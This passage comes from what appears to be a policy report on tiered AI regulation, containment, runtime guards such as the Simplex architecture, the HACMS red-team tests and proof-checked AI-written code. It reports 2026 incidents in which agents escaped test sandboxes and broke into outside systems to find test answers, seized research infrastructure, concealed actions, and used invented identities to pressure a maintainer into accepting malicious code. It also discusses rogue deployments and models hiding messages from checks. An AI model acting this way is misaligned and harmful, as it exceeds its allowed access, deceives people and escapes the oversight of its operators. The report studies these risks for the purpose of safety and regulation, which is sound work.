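For older products the assumption is nearly correct because their physical connections limit what they can do. A ship's steering controller connects only to the rudder, so at worst it can run the ship aground. It cannot take money from a bank account. A chatbot without tools is almost as limited, because its text has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent's limits depend instead on its access. If it has a browser and can run programs, it can send instructions to any computer that will accept them.

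Christiano defines low stakes in terms of ρ, the largest difference that any single decision can make. An engineer can estimate ρ for the steering controller from what it is used for. But if an agent that handles gym classes has open internet access, ρ depends on the most damaging thing it could do with that access, which may be unrelated to its task. This makes both ρ and the loss L in the threshold formula hard to estimate.

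A defender of use-based tiers can answer that the regulator described the use too loosely. Booking classes through one gym's website is a different use from booking them with unrestricted internet access, and a better rule would distinguish the two. I think this is right, but few existing rules make such distinctions. The EU AI Act's high-risk list classifies systems by purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and not by what else they can access. TR 5469 comes closer because its lowest usage level requires segregation between the AI and the safety function, but this protects only one safety function in one plant.

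### Agents outside their tasks in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes the task as part of an evaluation of its capabilities. Even so, a junior analyst might be given the same question, and it would not count as high-stakes under any use-based rule.

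The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got online anyway, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was running with reduced safeguards.

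The agents were looking for answers to their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Most agents already had the answer the test counted as correct, but they had concluded that the grader would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Some other agents declined to take part. The cause that OpenAI stresses, persistence at tasks that may be impossible, is not specific to cybersecurity. An agent asked to reconcile accounts that cannot be reconciled might persist too, though one trained on hacking tasks is presumably quicker to look for a system to break into.

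Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with models from two companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

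Those rates are not a reliable guide to other settings. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The prompts did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents believed the outside world was part of the exercise. But the faulty prompts only partly explain the behavior, since some agents that had everything they needed behaved the same way.

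Agents also sometimes exceed their instructions outside tests, when no evaluator has removed the safeguards. ITWeb reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with commercial systems. It found 698 incidents in which a system acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while general online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold. People share strange conversations more readily than dull ones, so 698 in 183,000 is not a failure rate.

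Together, the incidents establish the second premise. They also show that a test or routine task may not be sealed off from the rest of the world, even if someone has labelled it that way. It is still unknown how often agents with normal safeguards go out of bounds.

### Whether those actions could be catastrophic

None of these incidents led to a catastrophe. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and in Australia the main loss was trust. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a forecast by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told a conference in November that such events could easily occur in financial markets.

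The division itself provides a good argument against the third premise. Suppose a country has required assurable designs for reactor protection, grid control and weapons release. If the specifications for these systems cover intrusion as well as accident, an agent that strays from its task won't be able to break them. On this argument, a regulator need not care what a booking agent can reach, because everything worth protecting is already secure.

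This would work for a small shutdown system with few connections. It works less well for harm that builds up across ordinary systems, because no country could verify every program and every person an agent might use. The CrowdStrike outage stopped airlines and hospitals through an update to office computers, and an agent that got malicious code into a widely installed program could reach as many organizations. An agent can also act through people. The agent in AISI's worst case needed one volunteer to agree, and AISI notes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

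The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Whether it holds depends on how much more capable the agents become and how quickly defenders repair old software. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If regulators wait for a catastrophe to confirm the premise, they will act too late, but the evidence does not show that today's incidents are near-catastrophes.

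### Agents that nobody has released

The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was not a product, and no customer had assigned it a use. This is a problem for use-based rules, which usually apply only once somebody sells a system or puts it to work. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes a laboratory test probably does not count as such a trial. A second exemption in Article 2 covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

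AI companies also use their unreleased agents for daily work such as programming. The Act may cover some of these agents, because its definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use. But programming is not on the high-risk list, so the use-based duties would still not apply.

The Act has a separate, capability-based part for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which its provider must then assess and reduce. These duties mainly apply to models on the EU market. The Act's preamble would exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use affects nobody's rights.

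This internal use could matter more than any product. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, examined the agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without anyone at the company knowing, and they plausibly had a motive to do so. METR called the exercise a pilot and worded this finding cautiously. But four months after the assessment ended, OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's research infrastructure.

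The exemptions have a sensible purpose, because a rule that required proof of safety before any test would prevent the tests that reveal danger. AISI, for example, removes the filters from models to learn the worst they can do. A government could keep such research legal but regulate the laboratory. Biologists already work with dangerous viruses under rules of this kind, which specify the building, air filters and staff training whatever the purpose of the experiment.

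### Containment as a condition of the lower tier

The most natural way to repair use-based tiers is to apply the same idea. An agent would qualify for the lower tier only if its operator could show that it cannot act beyond its assigned use. The gym agent would have access only to one member's bookings. The research agent that Buhl and colleagues imagined working in an offline datacentre is low-stakes for this reason.

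Events in 2026 give some reason for optimism about containment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT set-up. It also calculated that its current monitoring, which reads an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, but no agent in those cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the records. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

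These findings are less reassuring than they look. The first two are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what had gone wrong. METR's collection includes only incidents that someone detected. A hundredfold improvement may also be too small. If an agent went out of bounds in one run in ten, the improvement would reduce that to one in a thousand, and a company with 100,000 runs a day would still have 100 failures daily.

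People must also act on the alarm. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, some six weeks before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI did not find the Medicare intrusion until August, in a review of billions of runs, and did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes one action a second can take 1,800 actions in that time. In Christiano's terms, this kind of monitoring reduces k, the number of decisions before a correction, but does not reduce ρ.

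A barrier that blocks the action in advance reduces ρ. AISI now holds that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". But OpenAI had tested such a barrier and still lost control, because the agents found faults in it that nobody knew about. If a regulator calls an agent low-stakes only because it is contained, and the agent could do catastrophic harm outside, then the containment is itself a high-stakes component. Under a rule that divides systems by stakes, it should therefore be an assurable design.

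That requirement may be realistic, since a barrier can be far smaller and simpler than the model behind it, and cutting a network cable takes no mathematics. Barriers sacrifice the most usefulness where an agent needs broad access to do its job. An operator can keep a protein-folding program offline and lose little, but an assistant that is supposed to compare suppliers, write to them and pay the one it picks would be much less useful offline.

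### Tools and systems that only answer questions

Developers could build systems that are less inclined or less able to cross a barrier, instead of building a stronger barrier. Aguirre wants trained models to remain tools, with people closely involved in the work and still making the important decisions. Several components, including ordinary software, could together do more than any one alone, in ways that people can follow.

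An approval step would have stopped the gym agent, since few people would knowingly approve cancelling a stranger's booking. It protects less against deception. In five of METR's 25 cases, the agent had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Approval also slows the work, and someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it.

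Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, would remove agency altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the system reports a probability instead of relying on a single theory. A user could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, and the system would answer without pursuing any goal of its own. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

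A system that only estimates probabilities has no goal that would lead it to break into a health agency. It could also help to restrain agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action does harm. But a programmer can turn a system that answers questions into an agent with a short loop that repeatedly requests the action most likely to obtain the data and carries it out. The operator would have to prevent this by limiting access, so some containment is still necessary. A Scientist AI would also be a trained model, so its developers would need evidence that training had not produced hidden goals. According to Seth and Sankarapu, behavioural tests cannot provide that evidence. The 2025 paper was also only a research plan, while companies were already selling agents.

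### The agents of 2026 under a capability-based tier

The remaining option is to stop classifying AI systems by use. The Future of Life Institute's tiers, published in February 2025, name no model later than OpenAI's o3, so the following application of its criteria to newer agents is this report's own.

| Property | What the Institute already counts as strong | Agents in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
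| Autonomy | Self-driving cars, trading bots | Took many steps on live systems, in July over several days, with nobody directing them |
| Generality | GPT-4 | Belong to general-purpose model families that write, program and do research |
| Intelligence | o3, for human-level reasoning | Come from later and more capable generations, and found security faults that specialists had missed |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 therefore plausibly belong in RT3, the tier for systems strong in all three properties. A developer could dispute the first row, on autonomy, because the definition requires that a system work "without significant human oversight", and a company may sell the same model with closer supervision. Aguirre's own version of the table also counts a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, which puts the supervised product in RT3 as well. A Scientist AI might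 also belong there, because a short loop would turn it into an agent. That would be odd, because the Keep the Future Human chapter on alternatives lists smart, general but passive "oracles" among the tools people should keep building.

No large trained model has the formal proof of controllability that RT3 requires. Aguirre's table sets a more flexible requirement, a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. But his required specifications also include alignment with human values, which nobody can yet state precisely enough to verify. Under either version, the leading agents of 2026 would have to come off the market.

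Even this strict tier would have dealt with the July incident only indirectly. The proof is a condition of deployment, and OpenAI never deployed the model that did most of the damage. The only requirement that would have applied is having a safety and security plan approved before training. The first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, during a training run, so the plan would have helped only if it had required better containment than OpenAI had.

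Governments therefore face a dilemma. Use-based tiers cost the economy little because they restrict only a few uses, but they miss an agent that acts outside the use it was deployed for. Capability-based tiers cover that agent because they apply to the model wherever it runs, but this means they also cover the most valuable systems AI companies make.

A mixed rule would ease the dilemma. Regulators could classify an agent by its use if its operator can show that it is contained, and by its capabilities if not. A hospital could then run a powerful model on its own records, behind a barrier that engineers have verified, without first proving anything about the model's inner workings. That burden would fall on agents with open access to the internet, other people's computers and money. Those agents could do the most damage, and customers would probably pay the most for them.

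## Guarding a trained model with a verified component

Cutting an agent off from the internet protects everything outside the barrier, but in many high-stakes jobs the model has to control something dangerous directly, such as a car. For these jobs, engineers can add a *guard*, an assured component that checks what the model is about to do and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A single product then contains both assurable and unassurable AI, and an operator can use deep learning in a high-stakes field without having to trust it.

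Engineers have long built safe systems around parts that nobody can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Too much morphine is lethal, and nobody can prove that a patient in pain will press the button correctly, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. It can prevent an overdose by, for instance, refusing any dose that would take the hourly total above a fixed limit.

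### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design of this kind, known as the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

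Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also has a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program. This works because checking a list's order is much easier than sorting it.

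Machines rarely allow such a check, since nobody can tell from a steering command alone whether it is the right one. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether a simple controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. It has an *advanced controller*, which performs well but is too complex to verify, a verified *simple controller*, which performs less well, and a verified *switch* that chooses between them. The design works as follows:

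1. Engineers define the *admissible* states, in which the machine breaks no safety limit. A car is in an admissible state if it is not touching anything.
2. They calculate the *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine admissible for good. A car one metre from a wall at full speed is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.
3. They shrink the recoverable region by a margin, because the switch checks only once per control period. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common choice of margin, which multiplies the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of the period.
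4. While the machine stays inside the smaller region, the advanced controller is in charge. When the switch finds the machine outside it, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine has recovered, the switch can give control back.

The proof covers the simple controller, the switch and the calculation of the region. It assumes nothing about the advanced controller, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is full of bugs, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out. A guarded trained model can therefore change without affecting the proof, whereas anyone who relies on testing must restart the count of failure-free hours after each change. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that the model could even go on learning while it runs the machine.

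Aircraft already use the idea. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A second controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which pilots had flown with for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second controller can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs only a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

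### When the switch must act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall. The simple controller can brake at 5 m/s², and the switch checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at 3 m/s² between two checks.

A car moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. From 20 m/s this is 400/10 = 40 metres, but a switch that waited until 40 metres would be too late. In one period of full acceleration the car covers

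20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m

and reaches 20.3 m/s. From that speed it needs

20.3² / (2 × 5) = 41.209 m

to stop. The switch must therefore act while the gap is still about 43.2 metres. Suppose a check finds a gap of 43.3 metres and leaves the advanced controller in charge, which then does its worst. At the next check, the car has 41.285 metres left and needs 41.209, so it stops about 8 centimetres from the wall.

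The answer depends on every number that the engineers put in:

| Change to the example | Gap at which the switch must act |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| The switch checks every 0.5 s | 56.6 m |
| The road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |
| Instead of a wall, there is a car ahead, also moving at 20 m/s, that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 18.2 m |

If the engineers assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the switch acts at 43.2 metres and the car can hit the wall at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). The proof would still be valid, but only for a dry road. In the last row, the guard interferes much less because it assumes the other car needs 25 metres to stop, but its guarantee then depends on that car's brakes.

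For a car and a wall, the recoverable region follows from a school formula. The calculation is much harder for most machines, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this difficulty is what constrains the switch. Engineers who are unsure of the region have to make it smaller, and then the simple controller takes over when nothing is wrong. The region may also depend on other parts of the machine. In the component-based Simplex paper, a rover has to reach a power station before its battery runs out. Whether it can do so depends on how its other components behave, and their advanced controllers may not guarantee that behavior.

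### Measuring the gap with a trained model

The calculation assumed the gap was known. In a self-driving car, a neural network often estimates it from camera images. If the network overestimates distances by 10%, the switch acts when the estimate is 43.2 metres but the real gap is 39.3 metres, and in the worst case the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). If the network doesn't detect the wall at all, the switch never acts.

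A guard offers little protection if it gets its measurements from the model it is guarding. This problem is easy to overlook because diagrams of Simplex show the two controllers as separate boxes, although they often share sensors. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, describes a version that sends all the necessary sensor data to both. Sharing is harmless if the sensor is a verified altimeter, but not if it is a camera that relies on a neural network to interpret its images.

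Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, treat this as the central problem in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They observe that every interactive system needs an accurate model of its surroundings. In self-driving cars and many other applications, a learned perception system builds that model, and on what they call the dependability perspective, nobody can assure that it is accurate. If the error were never more than 10%, engineers could allow for it by making the switch act at a reported distance of 47.5 metres. But no margin covers the case that matters, in which the network misses the wall.

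Engineers usually answer this problem by giving the guard its own simple sensors. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions by applying a few fixed rules to distance measurements from lidar or radar. A signal from a cable under the road could keep the car in its lane with only a few lines of code. Neural networks could still handle the cruise control and make the ride smoother, because a mistake there would at worst trigger the collision guard. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* adds that engineers can estimate the failure rates of sensor hardware and so quantify the remaining risk.

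The essay also proposes that the guard enforce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how a car must drive to avoid causing accidents. If other road users obey the law, a car that follows these rules will cause an accident only when its sensors are wrong. The essay accepts that a malicious person could hide a stop sign from the car, but replies that nobody blames human drivers when someone steals a stop sign. That is a reasonable answer for deciding who pays after an ordinary crash. It is less useful where failure would be catastrophic, because a reactor accident is just as bad even if the operator can show that someone else caused it.

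Simple sensors have limits, too. A radar can detect a reflecting object 40 metres away but cannot distinguish a child from a sheet of metal foil, so a guard that relies on radar alone must brake for both. Some rules also cannot be reduced to distances, since a car must recognise a red light to obey it. Installing a cable under every road would also cost far more than putting a camera in every car.

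Winther and Fredriksen describe unnecessary interventions as a problem of reliability, not safety. This is true of a chemical plant that can shut down at any moment and lose only money. It is at best partly true of a car that brakes hard on a busy motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A guard needs a fallback that is safe from wherever the machine is, so it can do less for machines that have fewer such fallbacks.

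### Design patterns and non-interference

TR 5469, the technical report whose usage levels describe where AI sits in a plant, also describes three ways to build a safe system around a learned component. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, presented them while the document was still a draft:

- *Back-up:* The system detects unsafe conditions and switches to a function designed without AI, which may perform less well. The back-up may simply do nothing, if that is safe.
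- *Supervision:* A supervisor limits the learned component to a safe subset of actions, which engineers work out in advance or the system calculates as it runs.
- *Redundancy:* Several learned components do the same job, and the system takes a vote or combines their outputs, with an extra safety reserve if needed.

Simplex is a form of back-up, and the morphine pump is a form of supervision. Redundancy is for when engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits. It is the weakest of the three, because every component that votes is still a trained model. Suppose three networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, at least two miss the same pedestrian about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each network's misses involve scenes that are hard for all three, the vote fails about once in 10,000, more than thirty times as often. The draft recommends making the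 networks as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, but as with separately written programs, engineers cannot assume that this makes their failures independent.

The first two patterns rely on a component that engineers can verify, so they work only if the trained model cannot make that component fail. Sha's three conditions are that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the architecture around it, that the simple component must always run on time, and that it must work correctly despite every fault the designers allowed for. Winther and Fredriksen include the same requirement in the safety argument for a plant that switches from an AI to its old controller when a monitor detects trouble. The argument must show that the monitor detects trouble early enough, that the old controller can avoid an unsafe state,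 and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

This *non-interference* rule is easy to break by accident. If both controllers run on one computer, a crash in the operating system stops them both. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the safety controller run in every control cycle. *S3A* (2012) describes one remedy, which is to put the switch and the safety controller on a separate chip. The rule is harder to keep when the trained model can write and run programs, because the threat is no longer limited to random faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained control of part of the company's research infrastructure. If a guard had been running on the same machines, they might have gained control of it too.

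### The HACMS attack tests

The best evidence that non-interference can survive a deliberate attack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA hired professional hackers, the "red team", to attack several vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software. The targets included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

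At the start, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. It found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control of the aircraft. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

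The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common kinds of error. They proved that the quadcopter would drop every message that was malformed or did not come from an authorised sender. The red team got another six weeks and full access to the design and code, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

The next test is more directly relevant to trained models. Few manufacturers can replace all of a machine's software, so the researchers left an unverified part in place, a camera application running on Linux. They put it in its own partition on top of seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof that programs in one partition cannot alter another without permission. The red team was given administrator rights inside the camera partition and could run any code there. In one test, it attacked while the quadcopter was flying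 and destroyed the camera application, but it could not leave the partition or affect the flight.

In February 2017 the Little Bird itself flew with a safety pilot on board while hostile camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely and the pilot never touched the controls. By then the researchers had also added a geofence, a verified monitor that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

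| Stage | What the red team had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Six weeks, documents and source code | It found serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same, with attacks by radio only | It could not break in |
| Quadcopter and Little Bird with a camera partition | The same, plus administrator rights in the partition | It destroyed the camera application but could not get out |
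| Little Bird in flight | Hostile camera software and an infected USB stick | Some subsystems fell, but the flight stayed safe |

These accounts come from people who ran or worked on the programme. Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (2021) also relies on a DARPA official for its report of a later public test, in which hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference attacked the quadcopter without success. The failed attacks tested only whether the proofs had left out an assumption that a clever attacker could exploit. Without the proofs, a few weeks of failed attacks would show little, for the same reasons that a short test shows little about a rare failure.

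From the start, the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded jamming and physical attacks. The proofs about seL4 do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long operations take. CompCert, a verified compiler, shows why such exclusions matter. Fisher and colleagues report that when researchers tested it with random programs, the bugs they found were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware.

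Separating the partitions also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the camera from sending false data to the component that plans the flight. The Little Bird's component checks the data before using it, and the aircraft can fly without its camera, but a self-driving car often can't drive without one. If a car's perception network ran in such a partition, it couldn't rewrite the brake software, but the car would still hit a wall that the network reported as empty road. HACMS shows that engineers can build the barrier a guard needs, even against skilled attackers, but the guard still needs measurements from a source other than the network.

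This is encouraging for agents that work on computers, because the main danger they pose is gaining access they shouldn't have, and a verified partition addresses that danger. Nobody has yet published a comparable test in which the attacker with administrator rights was one of the agents of 2026, which have found faults that specialists missed. Such an agent could not make a correct proof false, but it might be better than people at finding weaknesses the proof doesn't cover.

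### Gatekeepers and models of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues extend this kind of design from machines to AI in general by proposing a gatekeeper that checks a trained model's actions against a world model. In the braking example, the *world model* is the equations of motion with the worst-case acceleration, the *specification* is that the car never touches anything, and the *verifier* is the calculation that gives 43.2 metres. A gatekeeper for a power grid would have the same three parts, but its world model would have to describe how current, weather and demand interact.

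The world model lets a proof cover the outcomes people care about. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can show that a program never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but showing that no patient comes to harm requires a model of what the drug does to patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of proving that none can occur. The world model has to cover all of the system's future effects that matter to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that could not. The assumption that the advanced controller might accelerate at 3 m/s²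 is a small example, because it covers every milder action too.

The requirement for the world model is the hardest to meet outside engineering. Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to support such guarantees. The real world contains things that no modeller thought of, and a proof does not cover them.

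In a detailed published reply, supporters say that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. A model can also leave out most of the detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hard part was how the soft rubber of the bat meets the ball. The simulation represented the rubber as three imaginary springs, and the robot went on to win 13 of its 29 matches against people. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious back-up when the two differ. The gatekeeper can also approve actions for only a short time, so that the model doesn't have to predict far ahead. Supporters expect AI to help write the models, and they don't claim to have a solution to every risk from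 AI.

This reply is mostly convincing for physical systems. The robot is a weaker example than it looks, because nobody certified how wrong the three-spring model could be, and a robot that misjudges the rubber only loses a point. The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but a gatekeeper for a reactor needs a model whose errors never make a dangerous action look safe.

The reply did not satisfy commenters on the forum where it appeared. One complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood fields to show that the approach is feasible, but general AI to show that it is needed, and he wanted to see a demonstration. He also thought a monitor would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. That objection goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it still is. In the braking example, a sensor for wet roads would do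 this.

Another commenter asked the more damaging question of how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification saying that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows a reader to do anything after reading any message would be sound and easy to write, but useless, because every message could then lead to harm and the gatekeeper would block them all. To let some messages through, the model would have to rule out some of the things a given person might do after reading them, and no science of psychology can guarantee that. The commenter also asked how much valuable work would remain if AI were limited to tasks that people can formally check. Supporters of the division would have to answer that question too, since part of its appeal is that it would give up little useful work.

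The supporters suggest accepting a trained model's answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. Otherwise, the model could hide a message or a trick in its choice among several correct answers. With this rule, it can only give the one correct answer or decline. This would suit Sha's sorting program, because a set of different numbers has only one right order, but not a doctor's letter, which has thousands of acceptable wordings.

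### Which tasks a guard can cover

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticise the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They think engineers should put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and get safety from the rest of the system. The evidence from flight control and HACMS supports them when the system has other parts to rely on. But a chatbot that gives advice consists of a trained model, a text box and a reader, so there is hardly anything besides the model to rely on.

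A guard needs something it can measure without the trained model, a sound estimate of how fast that quantity can change, and a fallback that is safe. The following table applies these conditions to some tasks:

| Task | What a guard can measure | Fallback | What a guard can cover at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving morphine on demand | Total dose | Refuse the dose | Overdoses |
| Keeping a drone inside an area | Position | Turn back or land | Leaving the area |
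| Braking for obstacles | Distance, by radar or lidar | Brake | Most collisions ahead, with some false alarms |
| Driving in a city | Distances, but not what things are | Slow down or pull over | Part of the task |
| Running programs as an agent | Connections and file access | Block the request | Where the agent can go, but not whether its work is honest |
| Giving medical advice | A few numbers, such as a dose | Send the person to a doctor | Those numbers |
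| Persuading someone | Nothing relevant | None once the person has read the message | Nothing |

Bounded physical control is at the top of the table because physics limits how quickly things go wrong. A car cannot jump from 20 m/s to 40 m/s in a tenth of a second, whatever its controller does, so the switch has time to act. Nothing similar limits how quickly a sentence can take effect. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go back to bed, he may do it at once, and a simpler system could not have measured beforehand that he was nearly persuaded.

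A guard can check parts of some advice. If a chatbot recommends a medicine, a small verified program could compare the dose with a table of safe maximums and remove anything higher, as long as the dose appears in a form the program can read. The program could not judge whether the patient needs an ambulance instead. A second language model could review the whole answer and might well catch many mistakes, but because it is also a trained model, this would be redundancy, the pattern engineers use when they have nothing better.

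Guards therefore help the division most in fields such as aviation, railways and process plants, where an operator can keep the trained model's performance and still give a regulator a proof. They do much less for a national triage helpline. A government that wants assurance there must either accept evidence from trials, despite its limits, or keep the language model from giving the advice.

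## Using trained models to write verified software

Engineers can also combine the two kinds of AI by keeping the trained model out of the high-stakes system, so that no guard has to check the model's actions while it runs. The model writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies its specification, and the operator installs only the program. A machine can check the proof, whereas the safety of unverified AI-written code depends on how carefully people review it.

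### The generate-and-check loop

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed this as a general route to safe AI. They started from *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. Such a program comes with a proof that it meets certain specifications, so a computer can check the proof before running the program. Necula's original applications concerned fairly simple properties. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find proofs too complex for people to write, which would extend the method to whole systems. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. The loop has four steps:

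1. A person writes a specification, or approves one that a model has helped to draft.
2. A trained model writes a program and a proof that the program satisfies the specification.
3. A proof checker goes through the proof. If any step does not follow, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.
4. The operator installs the program only after the checker has accepted the proof.

The operator doesn't have to trust the model, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python, so an engineer could examine all of it. Sha's sorting program relies on a similar asymmetry, but it has to check every list it sorts, whereas a proof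 covers every input and needs checking only once, before installation.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof. They would begin with nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories and the chips that run advanced AI, so at first their plan would also divide systems by how much is at stake.

### A dose limiter and its specification

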